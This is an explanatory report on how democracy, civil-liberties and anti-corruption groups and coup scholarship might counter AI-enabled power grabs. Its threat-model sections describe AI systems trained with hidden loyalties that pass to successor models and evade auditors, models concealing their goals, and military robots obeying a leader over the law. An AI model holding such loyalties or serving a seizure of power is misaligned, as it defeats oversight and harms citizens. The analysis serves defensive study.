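# Democracy and civil-liberties organizations as a defence against AI-enabled power grabs

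## What an AI-enabled power grab is, and why existing organizations are being considered

An AI-enabled power grab happens when one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize largely unchecked power. The person might be a president, a general, or the chief executive of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google). No such power grab has happened. Researchers who study the possibility have in mind AI systems that outdo the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that a government or company can run in very large numbers.

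Few people work on this risk full time. Thousands work on related problems, including lawyers who sue presidents for exceeding their powers, investigators who trace conflicts of interest, volunteers who watch polling stations, and campaigners against mass surveillance. This report calls all such rule-of-law, anti-corruption, election-protection and civil-liberties groups "democracy organizations". Political scientists have also studied coups for decades. It is unclear whether any of them could take on the new problem with their existing methods. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the leading AI companies and many of the best-known groups are based.

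### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

Power here means the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist, a definition that *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* takes from the sociologist Max Weber. People have seized power illegitimately in several ways, and the method affects who is able to resist.

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, often soldiers, to seize control of the government. A small force can be enough because other soldiers stand aside once they believe the coup has already succeeded. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives several examples, including the 60 troops who removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, reports over 200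 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become less common in recent decades, and mature democracies almost never suffer one.

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful powers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, prefers the term "executive coup". In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he gave Venezuela as the best example of one carried through from start to finish. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. In Davidson's account, such a leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, and changes in the law shift more and more power to the executive. Eventually the old legal order is gone, though it is hard to say exactly when it ended.

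Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks by an elected government. Davidson's example is Hungary, which grew more autocratic as its government removed one check after another. Backsliding can turn into a self-coup, and where one ends and the other begins is politically disputed. Ekiert and Dasanaike (2024) distinguish backsliding, which voters can still halt at an election, from "dictatorial drift", the last stage before full autocracy. In dictatorial drift, the leader faces only weak constraints and no ordinary procedure can undo the concentration of power. Lawsuits, audits and election monitoring are tools for the period before this stage.

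Power concentration, the broadest term, means the gathering of power in few hands by any route, lawful or not, sudden or gradual. It can happen without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served people largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If machines do the work better, those incentives weaken, and anyone who insists on keeping humans involved loses out to competitors. An organization that works by catching officials breaking rules would have little to act on in that process, and more where someone deliberately seeks power.

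### Rulers who no longer need people

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the threat in detail in the Forethought report of April 2025. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, stall or leak information. The report's central claim is that sufficiently advanced AI could do these jobs without such resistance. It could also weaken the remedies that populations have used after a coup, since a strike has little force against a ruler who can replace the strikers.

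On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana. It had the guns, but discontent spread so widely through society that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. They needed the rest of the country to cooperate, whereas a regime with capable enough AI might not need that cooperation.

Specialists in autocracy have reached a similar idea. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) starts from a trade-off familiar in that field. A general capable of winning wars is also the one best placed to stage a coup, so dictators hire loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could let autocrats escape this trade-off, either by monitoring subordinates more closely or by replacing them. The "Good Luck!" in the title suggests that Gunitsky doubts this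 will work.

The Forethought report identifies three ways in which AI could make a seizure of power easier.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to whoever runs an institution, which would make a conspiracy unnecessary. A president, as the formal commander-in-chief, can press for military robots that obey presidential orders, and a crisis may leave little time to argue. Developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority when they conflict. Davidson points out on AXRP that American soldiers are a strong check today because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be, whereas current law might well permit robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief. A plotter could win even if only a tenth of the robots obeyed, provided the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

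The same problem arises in civilian offices, even without robots. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full. Forethought warns that a leader with cheap AI labour could enforce neglected laws selectively against opponents and extend surveillance, while replacing the civil servants who might have refused or blown the whistle. Electoral commissions are a particular worry because they exist to check the executive.

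AI systems could also carry a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. If AI systems did most of the company's research, the chief executive could tell them to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty. Those models could pass it on to their successors, which a military might eventually buy and test without finding anything. In 2025 developers could already train models to hide their goals, but only crudely, and the deception was easy to discover. The danger depends heavily on whether detection will keep up, which is uncertain. 80,000 Hours notes that the training data needed to produce such a loyalty might look odd enough to give it away, and that researchers can test a model's behaviour and study its internal workings. But auditors may not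 get to see the data, or may have much weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to powerful AI, since rival groups could keep one another in check if everyone had it. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs could leave fewer companies developing the most advanced AI, and a government might merge their work into one national project. Company leaders could also keep the strongest systems for themselves on security grounds, while AI replaces the researchers who now use them. A few people could then hack military equipment, design weapons in secret, or get better political advice than anyone else. They could also plant secret loyalties in AI systems that outsiders couldn't detect.

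The 2025 report assumed capabilities well beyond those of its day. By June 2026, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI systems find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, which is one of the skills on the list. The concentration of capabilities in a single company looks less advanced, since Cotra also observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other. That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of one company racing ahead, though a few months could matter a great deal if AI research speeds up sharply. It gives no assurance about who gets to use the best systems within each company.

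80,000 Hours lists several reasons to doubt that AI will lead to a power grab: AI may hit a ceiling in skills such as persuasion, automated research may not produce a runaway lead, and today's voters, media and institutions will fight to keep the power they have. A would-be usurper might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on its user. None of these reasons is conclusive. The third is essentially a prediction about organizations like those considered here, and it holds only if they notice a power grab in time.

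### What companies and governments would have to do

Forethought directs most of its recommendations at the companies that build AI and the governments that buy and regulate it.

It asks companies to:

- write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave, and into their contracts with governments
- let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, with access to the model's internals and training data
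- adopt security that binds even the chief executive
- disclose what their systems can do and who is using them, and share the capabilities themselves with several independent parties.

Governments should require these measures through purchasing terms, regulation and legislation. They should build technical expertise in the executive and the legislature, and bar the use of government AI for partisan ends. Military AI should come from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup. The report also advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

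A leader bent on seizing power could scrap many of these protections. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer three answers to this problem. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Removing transparency rules would hurt other powerful people, who might resist it. And many potential usurpers are probably opportunists who would not try unless an easy opportunity arose. These points are sensible, but the second depends on somebody outside the government and the company being organized, informed and able to object publicly.

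On September 29, 2026, leading AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which President Trump also signed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the document recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. The commitment falls well short of the independent audits and government oversight that Forethought had asked for.

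Civil society has a small role in the Forethought plan. The report's summary of who should do what includes "independent actors", who are to design and advocate rules, develop better technical safeguards and build consensus that the risk is real. The report also says that companies could share information with civil-society representatives where possible, and it lists civil-society groups among several parties that might get access to powerful systems. If a company keeps a powerful system to itself, the report proposes at least letting such outside parties monitor its use through logs and transcripts. Its recommendations do not include taking a government or a company to court, which is much of what several democracy organizations do. Scholars were more closely involved in the report, and its acknowledgments thank Erica De Bruin, Taeko Hiroi and Robert Kaufman, who have all published on coups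 or democratic backsliding.

Leaving out lawsuits looks like a gap. When the danger comes from a head of government, most of the government measures above depend on that person's own administration restraining itself. Legislatures and courts can compel it to, but they usually need someone to bring them a case, a document or a complaint.

### How few people work on it

The best-known figures on how neglected the risk is come from an 80,000 Hours profile that Hadshar first published in April 2025 and updated that December. According to the profile, a few dozen people at a handful of organizations work to reduce the risk, and fewer do so full time. As of September 2025, the only public round of grants that Hadshar knew of came to $4 million, with more money available privately. Both figures are about a year old in a fast-changing field, and both come from one informed person, but the risk would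 still seem neglected unless they were wrong by a very wide margin.

The profile also notes that many people in government, law, academia and civil society already work against ordinary concentrations of power. Hadshar made the same connection in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Qureshi, pointing to centuries of thinking about checks and balances. Yet the profile advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now and leave direct work to those well placed to do it, partly because clumsy efforts could backfire. Those well placed might include people who have spent their careers working to restrain presidents.

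### Which leaders are the danger

How relevant democracy organizations are depends a good deal on who is likely to seize power. If the main threat is a company executive with a secretly loyal army, their experience in suing governments is of limited use. They are much more familiar with the threat of a president who misuses state power.

The most detailed public estimates favour the second picture. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Routes involving heads of government account for more than half of that risk.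 In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader allies with one of the top AI companies. Routes led by a company leader account for only about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total, mainly because the company would first have to overcome its own government, which could notice the build-up of power and stop it.

These numbers are largely one author's judgment. The post describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, with wide ranges. They also depend on two assumptions, and a reader who sees an even chance that both hold would put this path at about 12%. The numbers may understate the problem because they count only outcomes in which a tiny group controls the whole future, which excludes a president who uses AI to end democracy in only one country.

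Other researchers weigh the threats differently. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post about the profile, Hadshar reported that some colleagues worry mostly about the head of an AI company, some about a head of state, and others about economic forces that don't require a bad actor. The ranking of routes is therefore little more than a reasonable working assumption.

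Even if the ranking is right, it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because American watchdog groups can do very little about a foreign autocracy that pulls ahead in AI. They have a better chance against an elected leader who joins forces with a company. Forethought describes one version, in which a head of state centralizes AI development in the name of national security and keeps the best systems for personal use. The leader wins landslide victories with precisely targeted campaigns. Surveillance spreads, prosecutors go after selected opponents, and the leader uses a cyberattack falsely blamed on a foreign power to justify emergency rule. Finally, the leader dissolves the legislature. Most of these steps are abuses of office that democracy organizations already resist, and they would leave traces along the way in contracts, budgets, court filings and election returns.

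These organizations' methods also depend on people. A court order works because officials obey it, and an investigation often begins with an employee who talks. If AI replaces those officials and employees, the methods become less effective, just as soldiers' consciences stop being a check if AI replaces the soldiers. The methods are therefore most promising in the years before such systems are in place, while the organizations can still challenge contracts and rules.

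The groups overlap in practice, and each uses more than one method. In outline, they and the scholars divide as follows.

| Kind | Two examples | Main tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil-liberties groups | American Civil Liberties Union; Electronic Frontier Foundation | Lawsuits and campaigns against surveillance and limits on speech |
| Rule-of-law groups | Protect Democracy; Brennan Center for Justice | Legal challenges and proposed laws to limit executive power |
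| Anti-corruption groups | Transparency International; Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington | Exposure of conflicts of interest through research, records requests and complaints |
| Election-protection groups | Common Cause; Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | Poll monitoring, voter hotlines and election lawsuits |
| Coup scholars | Erica De Bruin; Naunihal Singh | Data and case studies on why coups succeed or fail |

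## What research on coups and democratic decline offers

Political scientists explain the success or failure of a power grab mostly by the decisions of particular people, such as a colonel guessing which side the other colonels will take or a legislator choosing not to open an inquiry. Scholars have good data on many such decisions, but none of their datasets contains a case in which AI systems had replaced the people making the decisions. How far a finding applies to AI-enabled power grabs depends on whose decision it rests on and whether AI would have replaced that person.

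### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne compiled a standard list of coups from fourteen earlier datasets in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), and have kept it up to date. They count only overt attempts to unseat the sitting executive, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Their list has 475 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 235 succeeded.

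Other researchers get similar totals. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six datasets of 409 to 530 attempts each. The success rates work out at 40% to 51%, though the periods differ somewhat. Researchers disagree about individual cases more than the totals suggest. For their own list, Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and added 37 others. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne warned users to expect substantial revisions. It is still safe to say that about half of coup attempts succeed.

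About half of coup attempts succeed, which is surprisingly high for a venture that can end in execution. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their prospects justify the danger, so the success rate mainly measures how much risk they will accept. If that is right, AI that made coups easier might lead to more attempts while leaving the success rate roughly unchanged, so a stable rate would not be reassuring.

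### Coups as coordination games

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) is about what happens once a coup is under way. Singh spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed every coup attempt worldwide from 1950 to 2000, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016).

Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation where everyone has a reason to do what the others are doing. Each person's choice then depends on what they believe the others will do, and an officer who dislikes the plotters may still join them if everyone else seems about to. Singh argues against two familiar views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, and that it is a sort of election among officers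 won by the more popular side.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political views had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, which meant backing the likely winner. Both sides also hoped to govern the country afterwards, so they avoided a ruinous fight. The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were weak and that their troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their own soldiers would obey, and called off the attack on parliament.

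The theory predicts that coups led by generals should succeed most often, because their outcome looks decided from the start. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) reports figures from Singh that fit this prediction. Almost 70% of coups from the top of the military succeeded, compared with just over 40% of those led by majors and colonels and under 30% of those led by junior officers and enlisted soldiers.

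Albrecht and colleagues found an even wider gap when they sorted 477 coups by the officers' political position. Officers who already belonged to the ruling elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a junta, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for officers outside it. Rank and position usually go together, but Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both in 1952, when he led the Egyptian coup as an outsider, and in 1954, when he pushed out General Naguib as a member of the junta. Timing may explain some of the gap, since insiders can presumably wait for a better moment.

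Orbach, a historian of failed coups in Germany and Japan, accepts Singh's general theory but doubts some of the conclusions. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the data start in 1950. Singh also plays down ideology and civilians. Yet when Japanese officers rebelled in 1936 and some generals seemed sympathetic, the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt, and no one important could still support it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, but the president still reached the nation through an aide's phone. Angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup.

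These cases seem to fit the theory better than Orbach allows, because an emperor's order or a hostile crowd also changes what officers expect of one another. American soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution, which Davidson counts as a strong check, probably works the same way. Each soldier can refuse an unlawful order more safely if the others are likely to refuse too.

All of this depends on an officer's guess about other officers. An AI system that obeys the top of the chain of command makes no such guess, so a general would not have to convince it of anything. High position would become a greater advantage, and the doubts that now cause about a quarter of insider-led coups to fail would matter less. If developers had trained the system to refuse unlawful orders, and the training held, a general's show of confidence would have no effect on it. In both cases, people would make the important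 decision during the months or years in which they design, test and buy the system, rather than in the hours of the coup.

The outcome of a coup also depends on who leads it. Albrecht and colleagues found that, in authoritarian countries, coups by outsiders roughly doubled the likelihood of a transition to democracy in the same year or the next two. Coups by insiders had no significant effect on that likelihood, but they made a change from one autocracy to another more than ten times as likely. Obedient machines would most help coups by insiders, which have rarely led to democracy.

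### An illustration with ten units

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much direct command could matter. Suppose a country's armed forces consist of ten equal units, and a leader needs seven of them to take power. Some units obey the leader directly, as AI-controlled forces might. Each of the others independently joins with probability one half.

If the leader commands *k* units, at least 7 − *k* of the remaining 10 − *k* must join. A leader who commands two units needs at least five of the other eight, which happens in 93 of the 256 equally likely splits, a 36% chance. A leader who commands five needs only two of the other five, which happens in 26 of the 32 possible splits, an 81% chance.

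| Units under direct command | Others that must join | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | 36% |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 81% |
| 7 | none | 100% |

On these assumptions, a leader can get most of the way to certain success while half the army is still free to refuse.

In Singh's theory, each commander tries to end up on the winning side, so uncommitted units tend to move together rather than decide independently. In the extreme case, they all join or all stay out, with an even chance of each. The leader then succeeds half the time, whether starting with two units under command or five. Compared with independent decisions, this raises the chance of success from 36% to 50% for the weaker plotter, with two units, and lowers it from 81% to 50% for the stronger one, with five.

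However, the chance of success is unlikely to stay even, because once five units have visibly obeyed, the other commanders have good reason to expect the coup to win and to join it. The coup could become almost certain to succeed well before the leader commands seven. The chance of success could also collapse if the commanders had strong reason to believe that the five units would refuse an unlawful order. Public knowledge of how military AI would behave therefore affects the human officers too, and independent tests of that behaviour could discourage a coup before anyone gives an order, provided the officers find the tests credible.

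Units may also move together because they run on the same model. Suppose five of the ten units are AI units sharing one model, with an even chance that all five obey, while the other five decide independently, as before. The leader then succeeds about 41% of the time, compared with 17% if all ten decided independently. Identical systems share weaknesses, which is one reason for Forethought's advice that armies buy from several suppliers. However, if the five AI units reliably refused, the leader could not reach the seven units needed.

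The threshold of seven is the most artificial part of the example because it counts every unit that stays out as an opponent. In many real coups, including the one in Dahomey, most of the army does nothing.

### Rival security forces

Rulers have long tried to protect themselves by dividing armed force among several organizations. Erica De Bruin uses the term "counterbalancing" for building up presidential guards, militarized police or other forces outside the military's command. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. The later book version uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

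De Bruin also looked closely at sixteen coup attempts to see why counterbalancing works. Plotters may find it hard to coordinate with a separate force, but the more important reason was that members of the rival force have a motive to resist. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains, they develop interests of their own and expect the new rulers to demote or disband them.

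The strategy has serious drawbacks. Rulers who counterbalance do not face fewer coup attempts, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. New militias and intelligence services account for that rise, while presidential guards and militarized police have no significant effect. De Bruin suspects that soldiers resent the new forces, but can't rule out that rulers create them because they already expect a coup. Rival armed forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup there in 1965 led to civil war.

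Forethought proposes dividing military AI so that no one person commands enough of it for a coup. This resembles counterbalancing, but De Bruin's findings only partly support it, because members of a presidential guard resist to protect their jobs and status, which robots don't have. Two robot forces from different suppliers will not check each other if both obey the same president. The division would have to be between people with separate legal authority over the machines, and those people would need their own reasons to refuse.

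A more basic limit is that counterbalancing protects whoever is in power, including a ruler who is dismantling democracy. In the interview *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) said the book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States, and leaves out self-coups. Donald Trump's efforts to remain in power made De Bruin see the drawbacks of that narrow scope. De Bruin has since tried to connect research on coups with research on democratic backsliding, two largely separate fields.

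### Leaders who already hold office

The best coup data has the same boundary. Powell and Thyne count attempts to unseat the executive, so their list excludes a president who seizes unlawful powers, and would also exclude a company leader with no position in the state. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) identified the leaders of 474 attempts and found that civilians had led only a small number. The most detailed evidence on coups is therefore of little use for studying heads of government, who are the main threat in the Forethought newsletter's estimate.

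Data on power grabs by sitting leaders are newer and less settled. Goldsmith (2024) reviewed eight international datasets, found large discrepancies between them, and confirmed 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, or about two a year. Unlike slower takeovers, self-coups are sudden and illegal, and the leader takes a direct part.

Scholars of democracies write about "executive aggrandizement" and scholars of dictatorships write about "personalization", but they often describe the same kind of event. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) propose the broader term "incumbent takeover" for all such events, whether the leader closes parliament or evades a term limit. A long takeover can also turn a democracy into a dictatorship partway through, and they give Hugo Chávez's Venezuela as the example. The broad category is probably more useful to a watchdog group, because the group can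 respond without first deciding whether a self-coup has begun.

Nancy Bermeo's article *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes how open seizures of power and crude election-day fraud have become less common since the Cold War. Elected leaders now more often weaken democracy gradually and by legal means, and tilt elections long before the vote. Some soldiers still carry out coups and promise to restore democracy, but they rarely do.

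Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied sixteen countries for *Backsliding* (2021). In their account, polarization helps a would-be autocrat win office, and the leader then needs a legislature that will go along. Opponents struggle to find a moment to resist because the leader moves in small steps, each of which looks tolerable by itself. The most important decision in this process belongs to legislators in the leader's own party. AI could not legally replace them, and a leader who has their support would not need to. AI could matter more if it replaced the officials who now have to carry out what the legislature has allowed.

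### The United States in V-Dem's 2026 report

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has produced the most discussed recent measurement of American democratic backsliding. Its Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1, based on the quality of elections, political freedoms, the strength of checks on the executive, and the protection of civil liberties. Usually five or more specialists on a country score each of dozens of indicators, and a statistical model combines their answers.

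*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States' democracy score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179, and the report no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. Viktor Orbán took more than four years to cause a comparable decline in Hungary, and Narendra Modi took about a decade in India. According to V-Dem, only 36 of 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

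The steepest decline was in the index of legislative constraints on the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 as experts judged that Congress had become unlikely to question or investigate illegal acts by the executive. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, mostly on minor matters. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

US election scores held up, partly because V-Dem scores most aspects of elections only in election years. The 2025 figures reuse its assessment of the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. In a V-Dem statement, Staffan Lindberg, the project's founding director, called the 2026 midterms a critical test and said the country's score would drop further if the election indicators also fell. The midterms took place in November, too late for the 2026 report.

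Critics object mainly to the reliance on expert opinion. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, a partisan commentary, attacks the report for relying on subjective judgments. Some right-wing critics also call the project "Soros-funded" (KTVZ, 2026), although its funders include Swedish institutions, the European Commission and the World Bank.

A more careful version of the objection comes from the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who argued in 2024 that gloom about democracy worldwide leads experts to mark down their own countries. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues tested this on 334 of V-Dem's experts in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025). Of these experts, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Asking half of them about the world first made that half gloomier about local restaurants but barely changed their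 views of their own countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more improvement, they rated their own countries 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the other half, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is decent evidence against one kind of bias, but it does not settle the American case. V-Dem published the study, and only about a fifth of its experts took part, in 2024. The study did not examine whether experts on the United States share a dislike of one president that colours their scores. V-Dem's range for 2025, from 0.51 to 0.62, reflects disagreement and measurement error, and would not correct for a prejudice that most of the experts held. The direction of the change seems well supported, but its exact size and the comparison with Hungary deserve less confidence.

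Congress became a much weaker check on power in 2025, even though all its members remained in place. Keeping humans in their jobs is therefore not enough to preserve a check, because they can decline to use their powers. Nord and colleagues estimate that more than 300,000 federal employees left the government that year, and report that the president fired inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. A government that wants fewer independent-minded officials can remove them first and look for human or AI replacements later.

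Nord and colleagues list ten countries where democracy was recovering in 2025 after a period of decline. In five of them, the recovery began before democracy had broken down. In four of those five (Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala and Poland), it began when voters removed the governing party or leader. In the fifth, Lesotho, the prime minister's own party forced him to resign. Those turning points depended on voters who could still change their government and officials who would let the result stand. AI that advised campaigns or watched opponents would threaten voters' ability to change their government well before it replaced anyone.

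### Mass nonviolent resistance

When courts and legislatures fail, people can still refuse to cooperate. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to size. Far more people can join a boycott than a guerrilla army. A large and varied movement is also more likely to include friends and relatives of the soldiers and officials the government relies on, and some of those soldiers and officials then stop obeying it.

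The success rate has since fallen sharply. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, though violent ones did much worse. Campaigns had become smaller, with peak participation averaging 1.3% of the population, about half the level of the 1990s. They also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other noncooperation, and governments had become better at dividing them. This decline came before advanced AI, so AI cannot be its main cause, though digital surveillance may have contributed.

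Nord and colleagues put attendance at the "No Kings" rallies against the US administration on October 18, 2025, at seven million, or about 2% of the population. But a single day of marching puts much less pressure on a government than a campaign that keeps people away from work.

Singh's finding that street protests rarely stop a coup is compatible with this research because the time scales differ. In a coup, officers choose sides within hours or days, when a crowd has little time to form and few ways to influence them. Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns that lasted months or years, long enough for the government's supporters to change their minds. A group that organizes protests is therefore better suited to resisting a slow takeover or obstructing a new regime than to stopping a coup in progress.

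AI would probably weaken the finding about nonviolent resistance more than any other in this field, since that finding depends on the most people. As Forethought points out, strikes and police refusals to fire matter little to a ruler who can replace the people involved. The effect would be gradual, though. A ruler who has automated half the police still needs the other half, and a strike at the power stations or data centres that run the AI might do more damage than a general strike does now. Even so, judging by Chenoweth's figures, organizers seem likely to start from a weak position.

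### Scholars of autocracy on AI

In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argued that protest had become a leading threat to dictatorships, and that digital tools help rulers contain it. Autocracies that used more digital repression faced less protest and lasted longer. East Germany's secret police needed an enormous staff and a large network of informants to watch the population, whereas AI can sift messages and camera footage with far fewer people. Governments that increased digital repression also tended to use more torture and killing, and the technology probably helped them choose their victims.

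That study concerns the surveillance of citizens, which is a different task from replacing an army. It also compares countries, and a stable dictatorship may just have more money to spend on surveillance. It does support Forethought's point that AI could let a ruler avoid relying on people who might leak.

Other scholars doubt that AI will serve autocrats so well. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that dictators already suffer from bad information, because frightened subjects hide what they think. AI trained on such data may repeat the ruler's own assumptions and make them seem more certain. Gunitsky has similar doubts about automated henchmen. But a deluded ruler may govern badly and still hold on to power for a long time, so this objection bears more on how well an AI-backed autocracy would work than on whether one could arise.

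Capozza's theory suggests a different reason for caution. Under this theory, a plotter's influence comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra numbers add nothing. If so, a million copies of an AI system would be no more useful in a coup than a large mob, unless someone had given them control of weapons or a place in the chain of command.

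## Civil-liberties groups: surveillance campaigns and court cases

Civil-liberties groups know surveillance better than anything else a ruler might do with advanced AI. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) have fought government wiretapping in court for decades. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a policy group in Washington, presses Congress for stronger privacy laws.

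Some of this work already concerns AI. In 2020 the ACLU sued Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet. Under a 2022 settlement, Clearview stopped offering the database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to police in Illinois. In 2024 the ACLU won a settlement that stops Detroit police from arresting people based on a face-recognition match alone.

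The groups also want to close what they call the data broker loophole. American police generally need a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without one. The ACLU and CDT support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

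### How surveillance helps a ruler

Surveillance helps a ruler find and stop opponents before they organize, though it does not put anyone in power by itself. Resistance starts when someone calls a first meeting, or quietly asks the other officers in a regiment what they would do, and at that stage a few arrests or dismissals can stop it. Stopping a movement that already includes the soldiers' friends and relatives is much harder. People who think they are being watched may also never try to organize.

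AI could reduce the number of people needed for mass surveillance. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs an hour to piece together one person's contacts, movements and opinions. Covering a million people would take 500 analysts about a year, while an AI system might need only a handful of operators.

The system would not have to be very accurate to be useful to a ruler. Suppose 1,000 of the million people are organizers, and the system finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Its list would contain 900 organizers and 9,990 other people. A prosecutor who had to prove each case could do little with that list, but a ruler willing to dismiss, audit or frighten everyone on it would have about 99% fewer people to deal with.

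Civil-liberties groups usually warn about harms such as lost privacy, discriminatory profiling and people becoming afraid to speak, rather than about power grabs. The remedies they seek would still hinder someone trying to seize power.

### A rights lawsuit, step by step

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone who has suffered, or will soon suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Standing is hard to show when surveillance is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the ACLU represented lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who believed that the government was intercepting their communications with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was about to happen.

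The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to hear challenges to secret surveillance laws. People who cannot prove that anyone spied on them can bring a case if the law might apply to them and their own courts offer no real remedy. In 2021 the court found that Britain's bulk interception system violated the right to privacy, in a group of cases whose applicants included the ACLU.

The client must also claim that the government violated a constitutional right or a statute. Much surveillance breaks no clear rule. For example, an agency that buys location records can argue that it has not searched anyone, which is why the groups want a new law.

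Cases can take years, so lawyers often ask for an emergency order suspending a measure until the court rules. They usually have to show that they are likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that a later victory could not repair. A recent Florida case shows what can happen without such an order. A new state law lets five officials label a domestic group a terrorist organization without bringing charges. Florida gave that label to the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil-rights group represented by the ACLU. In November 2026 a federal judge protected the group's access to legal services but refused to suspend the designation, and its Florida chapter closed. An appeal might allow the chapter to reopen, but in a fast-moving crisis a delay of a few months could be too long.

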